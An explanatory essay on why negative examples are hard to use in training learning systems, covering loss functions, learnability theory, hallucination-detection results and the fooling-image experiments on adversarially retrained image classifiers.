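# Why negative examples are hard to use for steering learning systems, and what fooled networks and ensembles show

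## What is a negative example, and how is it used in training?

In machine learning, a negative example is an input or output labelled "wrong" that a developer uses to train a system. A positive example is labelled "right". For a program that recognises cats, a photograph of a dog labelled "not a cat" is a negative example. For a chatbot, a false answer marked as false is one.

Language models learn mostly from positive examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from requests paired with correct responses. In alignment, it learns from pairs of continuations, one of which people have labelled "accepted" and the other "rejected". Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*,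 note that labelled failures enter only at this last stage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that this stage differs from the others partly because it gives the model evidence about which type of response to avoid, as well as which is better.

Failures are attractive training material because they are easy to identify. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) observe in another chapter of their book, people can judge an output without knowing how to produce one. Someone who could not write a decent sonnet can still reject a bad one. But a system trained to avoid one failure often produces another, partly because of the arithmetic of training.

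### Logits, probabilities and a gradient step

A classifier assigns a label or a score to an input it is given, while a generator produces the outputs. A language model is a generator that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next word amounts to classifying the text so far, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. The practical difference is the number of options. A spam filter has two, while a language model typically has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, and the number of possible answers multiplies with each token it adds.

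ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that Hamdan and Yuret use, includes the question "Which substance is a compound?" The options are sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. The correct answer is table salt, but a model might pick salt water, which is a tempting choice but is a mixture.

The network first computes a raw score for each option, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

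pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. Suppose the logits are 1.2 for salt water, 0.9 for table salt, 0.1 for sodium and −0.5 for chlorine, numbers that Jurafsky and Martin use for four candidate words. The probabilities are then 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the total is fixed, an option can lose probability only if at least one other option gains some.

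Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of "salt water" is the probability of "salt" after the question, times the probability of "water" after "salt". Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add logarithms instead:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

The log-probability of an output is zero when the output is certain and falls without limit as it becomes less likely. The usual loss, which training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the right answer. For table salt, the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.1.

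Training reduces the loss by changing the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, θ for short. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss L would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Much of the trouble with negative examples arises because the same weights produce the logits for every option and every question, so a step taken in response to one answer also shifts the others.

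### Four uses of one wrong answer

The mildest use of "salt water" is as a labelled case for a classifier. The input is the question together with the answer, and the label is 0, for wrong. If ŷ is the classifier's probability that the answer is right, the loss is −log(1 − ŷ), and a gradient step pushes ŷ down. Because there are only two classes, any probability taken from "right" goes to "wrong", so a negative example specifies the correct output for a classifier. But the classifier still has to infer which property makes the answer wrong, and many properties could fit the label. *Classifying with Regression*, a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. If the dogs wear collars, a classifier can rely on the collar and ignore everything else. Similarly, a classifier trained on "salt water" could learn to reject mixtures, liquids, or any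 answer containing the word "water".

A reward model also judges outputs, but it gives each one a score, and developers use the score as the signal for training a generator. Its own training data usually come in pairs, with the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. Only the difference enters, so "rejected" means "worse than the other one", which is weaker than "wrong". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point about the winners: the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong. The reward model has to infer from a great many such rankings what people object to.

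Instead of training a judge, a developer can act on the generator directly, by adding a term to its loss that grows with the probability of the wrong answer. Welleck and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed such a term as a cure for dull, repetitive text. Their "negative candidates" at each step were tokens from earlier in the same passage. For a single candidate c the term, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives it, is

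L = −log(1 − p(c))

At a probability of 0.44 the penalty for "salt water" is about 0.58, and at 0.08 it would be about 0.08. The formula is the same as the classifier's, except that 1 − p now covers every other answer the model could write. The replacement has to come from what the generator already contains. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers. Each step is meant to raise the likelihood of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

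In reinforcement learning the wrong answer comes back as a number. The model, which this field calls a policy, writes an answer; a checking program or a reward model scores it; and training adjusts the weights so that the average score goes up. Let "salt water" score −1. The simplest update rule, REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log p(answer)

With r = −1, this is a step that lowers the log-probability of "salt water", called a negative gradient, and it can change the probabilities of other answers in unexpected ways. The same reward applies to the whole output, so if the model wrote a page of reasoning before its answer, every token on that page gets −1, including those in the correct steps. The choices that caused the error can be identified only over many attempts. Scoring wrong answers −1 and right ones 0 has, on average, the same effect as scoring them 0 and +1, because adding a constant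 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A model that never produces a right answer gets −1 every time, which on average gives it no direction.

A developer can also leave the failure as text and write "do not do this" beside it. In a prompt, this takes no training. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting leaves the weights unchanged and changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from it. Developers rely on this. The 1,700-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) prohibits providing information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model has to connect the words "do not" with the failure and determine what else they cover. "Do not offer mixtures as compounds" covers a whole kind of error rather than the single case in "do not answer 'salt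 water'." A developer can also put the marked failure into the training text. Ordinary next-token training then makes the failure more likely after the mark. Whether it also becomes more likely without the mark is an empirical question.

### On-policy and off-policy failures

Negative examples can be on-policy, meaning the current model has just produced them, or off-policy, meaning they come from another source, such as a person, a different model, or an earlier version of the same model. Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Archit Sharma, describes an on-policy loop of sampling the current policy, labelling the new failures, retraining, and repeating. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the model being trained. Unlikelihood training has an off-policy version, which penalises tokens at each position of an existing text, and an on-policy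 version, which penalises repeats in a continuation generated by the model.

The effect of a negative example depends on whether it comes from the model's current output or from a fixed file. If we treat the logits as directly adjustable, a REINFORCE step with a reward of −1 lowers the logit of the failure in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose training has already reduced the probability of "salt water" to 0.01. The push against it is then 0.99, close to full strength. In an on-policy loop that hardly matters, because the model writes "salt water" only once in a hundred attempts, so the push averages about 0.01. If a developer applies the same rule to a fixed file, the failure appears on every pass and gets nearly the full push each time, although the model has almost stopped making the mistake. An on-policy loop will also catch new failures, such as a shift from "salt water" to "chlorine", which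 an old file may not include. However, each new set of failures has to be labelled.

### What the label leaves open

Push "salt water" down from 0.44 to 0.10, and the unlikelihood penalty falls from 0.58 to about 0.11. The penalty depends on that one probability alone, so it is identical in these two invented outcomes:

| Answer | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt water | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
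| table salt | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| sodium | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| chlorine | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

In outcome A the model now gets the question right. In outcome B it has swapped one wrong answer for another. The label on "salt water" doesn't determine which outcome occurs; that depends on the existing weights or other training data. The central difficulty with negative examples is that they rule out an answer without specifying the right one. A positive example avoids this problem because raising the probability of "table salt" towards certainty lowers the probability of all the wrong answers, without anyone having to list them.

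The label also doesn't specify how broadly the model should apply the correction. The model might stop saying "salt water" for this one question and offer "brine" instead. It might stop offering mixtures whenever a question asks for compounds, which is the intended lesson. Or it might avoid any answer containing the word "salt", including the right one. All three changes fit the example, and the person who wrote the label doesn't control which one the model makes. A near miss, which is a wrong answer that differs from a right one in only a few respects, narrows the possibilities.

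People still seem to manage with knowledge of this kind. Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, complained that the expert systems of his day, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, held almost nothing but positive rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". He argued that much of competence looks more like the rule that someone close to a precipice should not walk towards it. Such knowledge is hard to study because an observer sees the move an expert makes but not the moves the expert ruled out. Minsky did not measure how much expertise is of this sort, and he posed his boldest suggestion, that people may learn more from negative reinforcement than from positive, as a question.

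The essay also sketches how a machine might hold such knowledge. One design has an A-brain, which deals with the world, and a B-brain, which observes only the A-brain and steps in when, for example, the A-brain starts repeating itself. A reward model that scores a generator is similar. Minsky also wanted prohibitions to shape the search in advance so that bad options never come up, just as a person leaving a room doesn't consider the window. Training a generator's weights to make a failure less probable is an attempt to do this. But the precipice rule helps a walker who can already walk and has safe ground in most other directions, and it helps a learner without those advantages much less.

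*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, argues that prohibitions are easier to state in full than preferences. What makes one answer better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and the tone in combination, whereas anyone can check for a false fact or a contradiction separately. Each added prohibition rules out more answers and never readmits one that an earlier prohibition excluded. With enough prohibitions, the paper argues, a model that learned to write well in pretraining will mostly find acceptable answers among those that remain. The paper draws on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations proves it.

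This works better for a written list of rules than for a trained network. Adding a rule to a list leaves the other rules intact, but gradient steps change shared weights, so a later step may undo an earlier one. An answer can also break no rule and still be unhelpful. In one of the sample preference pairs that Jurafsky and Martin print, the question is about malaria and the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is." That answer makes no false claim about the disease and contradicts nothing. Cheng grants that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and would leave them to positive preferences.

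## How much can a labelled failure tell a learner in principle?

Information theory measures in bits how much a fact raises the probability a learner assigns to the right answer, and each bit doubles that probability. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and the learner considers them all equally likely. If a teacher reveals the right one, its probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1, a gain of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If the teacher instead marks one answer as wrong, 999 remain, and the probability of the right answer rises from 1/1,000 to 1/999, a gain of 0.0014 bits. The positive example therefore carries almost 7,000 times as much information as the negative one.

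The general formula comes from the same arithmetic. A learner that gave a wrong answer probability p has 1 − p left after ruling it out. To make the remaining probabilities add up to one again, it divides each of them by 1 − p, so the right answer gains

information = −log₂(1 − p) bits

| Probability the learner gave the wrong answer | Value of the label, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 |
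| 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 3.32 |
| 0.99 | 6.64 |

In the chemistry question, the model gave "salt water" a probability of 0.44 and "chlorine" 0.08. Ruling out "salt water" gives 0.84 bits of information and should raise the probability of "table salt" from 0.33 to 0.59. Ruling out "chlorine" gives about a seventh as much information. The unlikelihood penalty is the same formula with a natural logarithm, so the penalty of 0.58 for "salt water" is the same quantity as 0.84 bits.

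A failure therefore teaches most when the learner was likely to commit it. Labelling a confident mistake provides several bits of information, while labelling a mistake the model would hardly ever have made provides almost none, however bad the mistake is. This favours on-policy failures over off-policy ones, and it is one reason training on penalties alone is more likely to work in a model that already gives the right answer a fair share of the probability.

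Each label also provides more information when fewer answers remain. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the first 500 labels together provide one bit, because they halve the number of possible answers. When only two answers remain, a single label provides one bit.

These figures assume an ideal learner that redistributes the rejected answer's probability among the other answers in proportion to their existing probabilities. A network trained by gradient steps may not do that, as the invented shift from "salt water" to "chlorine" illustrated. The figures also assume that the label rules out only one exact answer. For long outputs, such a label provides almost no information, because even a language model's most probable paragraph has a tiny probability as an exact string of tokens, and ruling it out leaves every paraphrase in place. To provide much more information, the label has to count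 against a whole kind of output. If half the model's probability lies on answers that present mixtures as compounds, learning to reject all such answers provides one bit, but the label doesn't specify which kind of answer to reject.

### The next poison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, illustrated this difficulty with an AI system that has to make a burrito people can safely eat. Its trainer shows it five burritos and five things that aren't burritos, and it adopts the simplest rule that separates the two groups. None of the ten contains poison, so the rule doesn't mention poison, and a burrito laced with botulinum toxin passes.

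Suppose the trainer adds a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the negative examples. The learner can fit the data by adding "no botulinum toxin" to its rule, but a burrito containing ricin still passes. If the trainer adds a ricin example, a burrito containing radioactive iodine-131 still passes. The labels are all correct and the rule fits every one of them, yet the trainer still has to think of each poison in advance, which is the work the trainer hoped to avoid. These omissions matter more if the system searches hard for the output that best satisfies its rule, because such a search can find the odd cases that the rule wrongly admits. Yudkowsky proposes a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the good burritos while admitting as few other things as possible.

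The argument shows only that a learner can fail to exclude the next poison. "No botulinum toxin" is the simpler rule only for a learner without a ready concept of poison, and a language model trained on a lot of toxicology text probably has that concept. A single example might then be enough for it to exclude the whole category. But the trainer would have trouble telling which rule the model learned, because "no botulinum toxin" and "nothing poisonous" agree on every example in the file and differ only on poisons that nobody included.

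### When positive examples are not enough

Some results in learning theory seem to point the other way, because they show that for some tasks a learner can't succeed without negative examples, however long it studies. They go back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 described learning as a game. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, the true statements about chemistry, or some numbers. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and a teacher secretly picks one as the target. The list can be infinite but has to be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step the teacher reveals something about the target and the learner names a candidate. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, after finitely many steps, it names the right candidate and keeps naming it forever. It doesn't have to know that it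 has reached that point.

Gold compared two kinds of teaching, "text" and "informant" (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). A text presents every string in the target language at least once, in any order. An informant goes through all possible strings and correctly labels each one as inside or outside the language.

Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, one set for every n, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. No strategy can learn every one of these sets from positive examples alone. The teacher shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} might be the target. The teacher then repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner ever refuses to move to the next set, it fails on that set. If it always moves, the teacher ends up showing every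 number, so the target was the set of all positive whole numbers and the learner never settled on it.

With an informant the task is easy. The learner guesses "all numbers" until the teacher marks a number as outside the target. If the teacher never does, the guess was right from the start. After the first such mark, the learner switches to the set that ends at the largest number it has seen marked as inside, and this guess becomes correct as soon as the target's largest member appears. Any single negative example is enough. If the target is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, a label on 1,000,000 works as well as a label on 6, because either one refutes "all numbers" and positive examples can then identify the largest member. A learner that had given "all numbers" a probability of one half gains at least one bit from the negative label.

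In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Every language on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings such that no other candidate containing them lies entirely inside the language. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess that language without the risk that a smaller candidate inside it is the real target. In the example, the set {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}, since every candidate that contains n is at least as large. "All numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains that set but is smaller than "all numbers". If "all numbers" is removed from the list, the learner can succeed from positive examples by guessing the set that ends at the largest number seen so far.

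Many collections fail Angluin's test. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, recall that Gold proved identification impossible even for the regular languages, a simple family that finite-state machines can produce. The obstacle is overgeneralisation, because positive examples eventually refute any candidate that lacks part of the target but never refute one that contains the whole target and something extra.

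Cognitive scientists applied Gold's theorem to children. Johnson (2004) examines the argument that if children hear only correct sentences, an innate mechanism must keep them from settling on a language that is too large, and notes that views differ on exactly what the theorem shows. Scholars also dispute the premise. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone contentious, and cites research arguing that conversations between parents and infants contain negative examples. In the innateness argument, the substitute for negative examples is a list of candidates that leaves out the overly broad rules from the start.

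### Detecting false statements

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) connected Gold's game to hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce. In their version, the target K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements that a given model can produce. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether any statement belongs to G. From some point on, it must always answer correctly whether all of G lies inside K.

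They proved that a detector that learns only from true statements can succeed for exactly those collections that are identifiable in the limit. In one direction, a learner that has identified K can go through the possible statements one by one and look for any that are in G but outside K. In the other direction, a working detector can be run on every candidate language as though that candidate were the model's output. The positive examples eventually rule out each candidate that lacks some true statement, and the detector flags each one that contains a false statement. The earliest candidate on the list to pass both tests is K itself, so a working detector would solve the identification problem. That problem is unsolvable for most collections of interest, so no such detector can exist for them.

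Labelled false statements reverse the result. If the teacher goes through every possible statement and marks it true or false, a detector exists for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model can produce each statement marked false. It declares that the model doesn't hallucinate until it finds a false statement the model can produce, and then declares that it does. Any false statement in G must come up sooner or later, so the verdict is eventually correct.

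This detector never generalises from one false statement to another, and it doesn't even use the list of candidates. In Yudkowsky's example, it would catch the ricin burrito only when the teacher got to ricin. So the theorem is compatible with his argument, and in a sense it depends on the labour he wanted to avoid.

Karbasi and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is rather loose, because the theorem assumes a teacher who labels every possible statement correctly, while human annotators label a small sample of outputs and often only rank them. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

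### Producing valid outputs without correction

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the target language to producing new strings from it. Their generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces is valid and hasn't appeared among the examples. It sees only positive examples and gets no feedback on its outputs. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including those on which identification fails.

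Let the candidates be "all whole numbers from −n upwards", one for each n, plus "all whole numbers". This is the earlier example reversed, so positive examples can't identify the target. But a generator that always writes the number just above the largest one it has seen will never make a mistake, even without identifying how far down the target goes.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the general algorithm, which extends the same idea. After n examples, the generator builds a chain of candidates that fit all of them, with each candidate contained in the one before. It then writes an unseen string from the last candidate in the chain whose number on the original list is at most n. After enough examples, the target stays in the chain permanently. Every later candidate in the chain is a subset of the target, so a string from any of them is valid.

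The drawback is narrow coverage. In the whole-number example the generator only ever moves upwards, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that their general algorithm may likewise draw on ever smaller parts of the target. They asked whether a generator could avoid mistakes and still cover the whole language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that it can't if the collection of possible languages isn't identifiable in the limit. The proof covers any generator for which one can compute whether a given string is among its possible outputs, which includes every system that writes one token at a time. If the generator's range matched the target exactly, a learner could use it to check which strings belong to the target. The learner could then identify a language that is unidentifiable under Angluin's condition. Allowing the generator to miss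 finitely many valid strings doesn't help if it must also settle on a fixed range of outputs.

Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that adding negative examples makes error-free generation with full breadth possible for every countable collection. People usually assume that negative examples are for preventing mistakes, but in this theory a generator can learn to stop making mistakes without ever seeing a failure, by restricting itself to safe outputs. A chatbot that only ever produced one true sentence would never hallucinate, for example, though nobody would want it. The generator needs failures to learn where the valid outputs end, so that it can produce all of them.

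A learner can achieve partial breadth without negative examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually covers at least half of any target from a countable list, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the examples it receives, and those may make up the other half. A learner therefore needs negative examples for complete coverage.

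Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a generator that can ask whether a particular string is in the target, so every "no" is a labelled failure that the generator chose. They proved that if a generator can succeed on a collection with finitely many questions, some generator can succeed on it with none. Unlimited questions, however, make generation possible for some additional, uncountable collections and allow a learner to identify the target in every countable collection. The result for finitely many questions concerns only eventual success, so a few well-chosen questions could still save a generator a great deal of time.

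### Counting the mistakes

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game only requires a generator to stop making false statements eventually, so one that makes a million of them first still succeeds. Several papers from 2026 study what happens before the false statements stop.

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count the total number of mistakes rather than the time of the last one. The two can be very different. If two candidate languages have exactly a million strings in common, and the teacher presents those first, a generator can stick to the shared strings for a million steps and then make its only mistake when they run out.

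Their generator still sees only positive examples and is never told directly that it has made a mistake. It gives each of N candidates a starting weight of 1. At every step, it adds up the weights of the candidates that contain each unseen string, and writes the string with the largest total. The teacher then reveals a valid string. Candidates that don't contain it drop to zero weight. Candidates that contain it but don't contain the string the generator wrote double in weight, because if one of them is the target, the generator has just made a mistake.

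The total weight never rises. The generator chose the best-supported string, so the candidates containing its string weighed at least as much as those containing the teacher's, and the weight that the update removes or leaves behind is enough to offset the doubling. The weight of the true language therefore never exceeds N. Each real mistake doubles that weight, so the generator can make at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 9.97 bits, so with 1,000 candidate languages the limit is nine mistakes. For every N, there is a collection of languages on which no generator can guarantee fewer mistakes than this limit.

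With an infinite list, the bound is roughly 3 log₂ i mistakes, where i is the target's position, or about 30 for the thousandth language. However, for one collection that Kleinberg and colleagues constructed, any generator that matches the best earlier guarantees on the time of its last mistake must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i, or about a thousand for the thousandth language. To finish early on the languages near the top of the list, the generator has to keep guessing as if one of them were the target, and many of those guesses are wrong if the target is further down.

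Panigrahi and colleagues allow mistakes to continue forever but limit how often they occur. This makes nothing new possible for countable lists, where a generator can already stop making mistakes altogether. For uncountable collections they found a strict hierarchy, in which every error rate above zero is the lowest long-run rate any generator can achieve on some collection. They also constructed a collection for which an opponent can stop any generator from ever producing a correct string. More positive examples don't help in such cases, because the possibilities are too varied for any amount of evidence to narrow them down.

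### Eventually, and in practice

The theorems in favour of negative examples assume a teacher who eventually labels every string, and they set no limit on time or data. *Language Generation* (2025) points out that the time to success in the limit can depend arbitrarily on the target and on the order of the examples, so these guarantees give no useful estimate of how many examples a learner needs. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* adds that this literature has largely ignored limits on computation. The data also have to be accurate. Bai and colleagues found collections that a generator can handle with clean examples but not if the teacher presents even one invalid string as a positive example.

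*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages, each containing every string except a finite set of exceptions. The collection is countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually produces only valid strings. But over any fixed number of steps, it can be wrong every time, because an opponent can wait for each output, add it to the exceptions, and show the generator only strings that it hasn't written. After a million steps the generator has made a million mistakes, and the set of exceptions is still finite, so the language still belongs to the collection.

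Labelled failures wouldn't prevent this. If the opponent marks each of those outputs as wrong as soon as it appears, the generator avoids repeating it, but the next output can be another exception, because a label on one string in this collection gives no information about the others. An informant would eventually label every exception, but a developer with a budget for 50,000 labels might not.

This is Yudkowsky's argument in mathematical form, with poisons as the exceptions. It applies in full to a learner for which botulinum toxin, ricin and iodine-131 have nothing in common. A learner whose main alternatives are "any burrito" and "any burrito without poison" is closer to the example with sets of numbers, where labelling any one number outside the target was enough to refute the overly broad rule.

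## Does training on the failures an adversary finds stop it from finding more?

Yudkowsky's trainer has to think of each poison in advance. A search program could find such cases instead. It looks for inputs that the current network gets wrong, the developer labels them and retrains the network, and the search starts again. Researchers call the searcher, whether a program or a person, an adversary, and the loop adversarial training. Many of the negative examples it produces are confident mistakes, which are the most informative kind to label. But the adversary stops finding failures only if the network learns what they have in common.

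Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran an early test of this with image classifiers.

### How search produced the fooling images

They attacked two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and it misclassified 0.94% of them. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million images, into 1,000 classes such as "starfish" and "baseball". Its top answer was wrong for 42.6% of the photographs.

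Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every step it copies one of these images, alters the copy at random and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the current best image for any class in which it gets a higher confidence score. The algorithm selects only for confidence, so nothing pushes the "starfish" image to look like a starfish to a person.

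Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways. The first used one number per pixel, or three for colour. Evolution started from random noise, and the results looked like television static. The second used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. A single mutation to the network can change the whole picture, and the results have stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs. The researchers had hoped these images would be recognisable, because people on the website PicBreeder had bred recognisable pictures from the same kind of code by picking the ones they liked.

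They also used gradient ascent, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class.

All of these methods produced fooling images, which people can't recognise but which a network assigns to a familiar class with high confidence. For digits, evolution reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. The network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. Pattern images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on correctly classified real photographs was 86.7%, so a developer couldn't have screened out the fooling images by raising the confidence threshold.

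The images gave some clues about how this happens. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Deleting some copies of a repeated motif often lowered the confidence a little, as though each copy counted as more evidence for the class. A classifier needs only features that separate a class from the other classes, and an image can have those features without containing the object.

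### Fifteen rounds with digits

An obvious remedy is to give the network a separate class for such images. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class, "fooling images", to the ten digits. For the first retraining, this class held 6,000 pattern images, about as many as each digit has. They took these from both the first and last generations of evolution for variety. They then trained a new network on the enlarged set, evolved images to fool it, added 1,000 of them to the eleventh class, and repeated this until they had fifteen networks.

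| Round | Fooling images in training | Share of training set | Median confidence of new fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 9% | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 10% | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 12% | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 13% | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 14% | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 15% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 17% | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 18% | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 19% | 99.48% |
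| 11 | 15,000 | 20% | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 21% | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 22% | 99.93% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 23% | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 24% | 99.15% |

The median score for new fooling images fell to 72.52% in round 4 and 76.13% in round 7, but each time the next network, trained on a thousand more negative examples, was as easy to fool as before. By round 15, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and half of the new ones still scored above 99.15%.

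The networks easily learned the examples they were given. The fifteenth network's error rate was 0.95% on 10,000 real digits and 0.79% on a validation set that combined those digits with 2,300 fooling images from earlier rounds. That is about 95 errors on the digits and about two on the old fooling images. The network could therefore recognise nearly every fooling image of the kinds it had trained on, but evolution kept producing others that it classified as digits. A developer who checked only the old failures would have concluded that the problem was solved.

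### One round with photographs

The same method worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class containing 9,000 fooling images, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool it. Median confidence in the evolved pattern images fell from 88.1% for the original network to 11.7% for the new one.

This result required over-representing the negative examples, because retraining didn't prevent fooling without the imbalance. The fooling class was roughly seven times as large as an ordinary ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 training images. Over-representation alone doesn't explain the success, though, because it didn't help with digits. The number of rounds doesn't explain it either, since the median for digits was still 97.42% after one retraining.

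Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet and MNIST results differ because of how easily each network can tell the negative examples from the positive ones. A pattern image looks very little like a photograph, with its textures, shadows and backgrounds, so the ImageNet network could rely on the style of the images. An MNIST digit is a few strokes on a plain background, much like what a pattern generator draws. As evidence, they point out that the retrained ImageNet network's error rate was 41.0% on the enlarged set but 42.6% on the original photographs, so the new class must have been easier than the other thousand.

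The paper also reports a direct test on 70 PicBreeder images that people could recognise. The retrained network put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although it had never seen pattern images like these. The paper counts these as correct answers because the images came from a pattern generator. A developer who wanted the network to reject only unrecognisable images would count them as mistakes. The label "fooling image" did not specify which property made the images wrong, and the network seems to have learned something close to "drawn by a pattern generator".

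That rule works as long as the adversary keeps using a pattern generator. Nguyen and colleagues had two other sources of fooling images, static and gradient ascent, but they report the fall to 11.7% only for pattern images. They also retrained the ImageNet network only once, so we don't know whether evolution would eventually have found a style of pattern image that fooled the network.

### High confidence far from the data

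Why should there always be more fooling images? Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, while its training data occupy only a tiny part of it. A 28-by-28 picture with 256 shades of grey can take about 10^1888 different forms. Training on 60,000 digits determines where the borders between classes run near those digits, and the borders then extend through everything else. An image that resembles no digit at all still falls on one side or the other, and if it lies deep inside the region for "3", the network calls it a 3 with near-certainty. On this account, 19,000 fooling images adjust the borders in a few places and leave the adversary an enormous space to search. (The authors thought that a model of which images are likely at all might be harder to fool, but such models didn't yet scale to ImageNet.)

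Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because each unit is either on or off, the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

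Now take almost any input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Beyond some value of α, the path must therefore stay in one region for good. There, the logit of class k is

z_k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into near-certainty. With two classes and the constants a_k set to zero, a lead of 0.5 at α = 1 gives a confidence of 62%. At α = 10 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, and at α = 20 it is 99.995%. The only condition is that no two classes have the same v_k in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider very mild.

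Radial basis function networks behave differently. They score an input by its closeness to stored training points, and Hein and colleagues also proved that as the input moves away from those points, the scores fade and the classes become about equally likely.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely. The paper therefore includes a test in which random noise is scaled up until the network is 99.9% confident. The typical factor needed was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After the scaled pixels were forced back into the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still had a confidence above 95%. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' account for images with valid pixel values, and in these networks the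 high-confidence regions were easy to reach.

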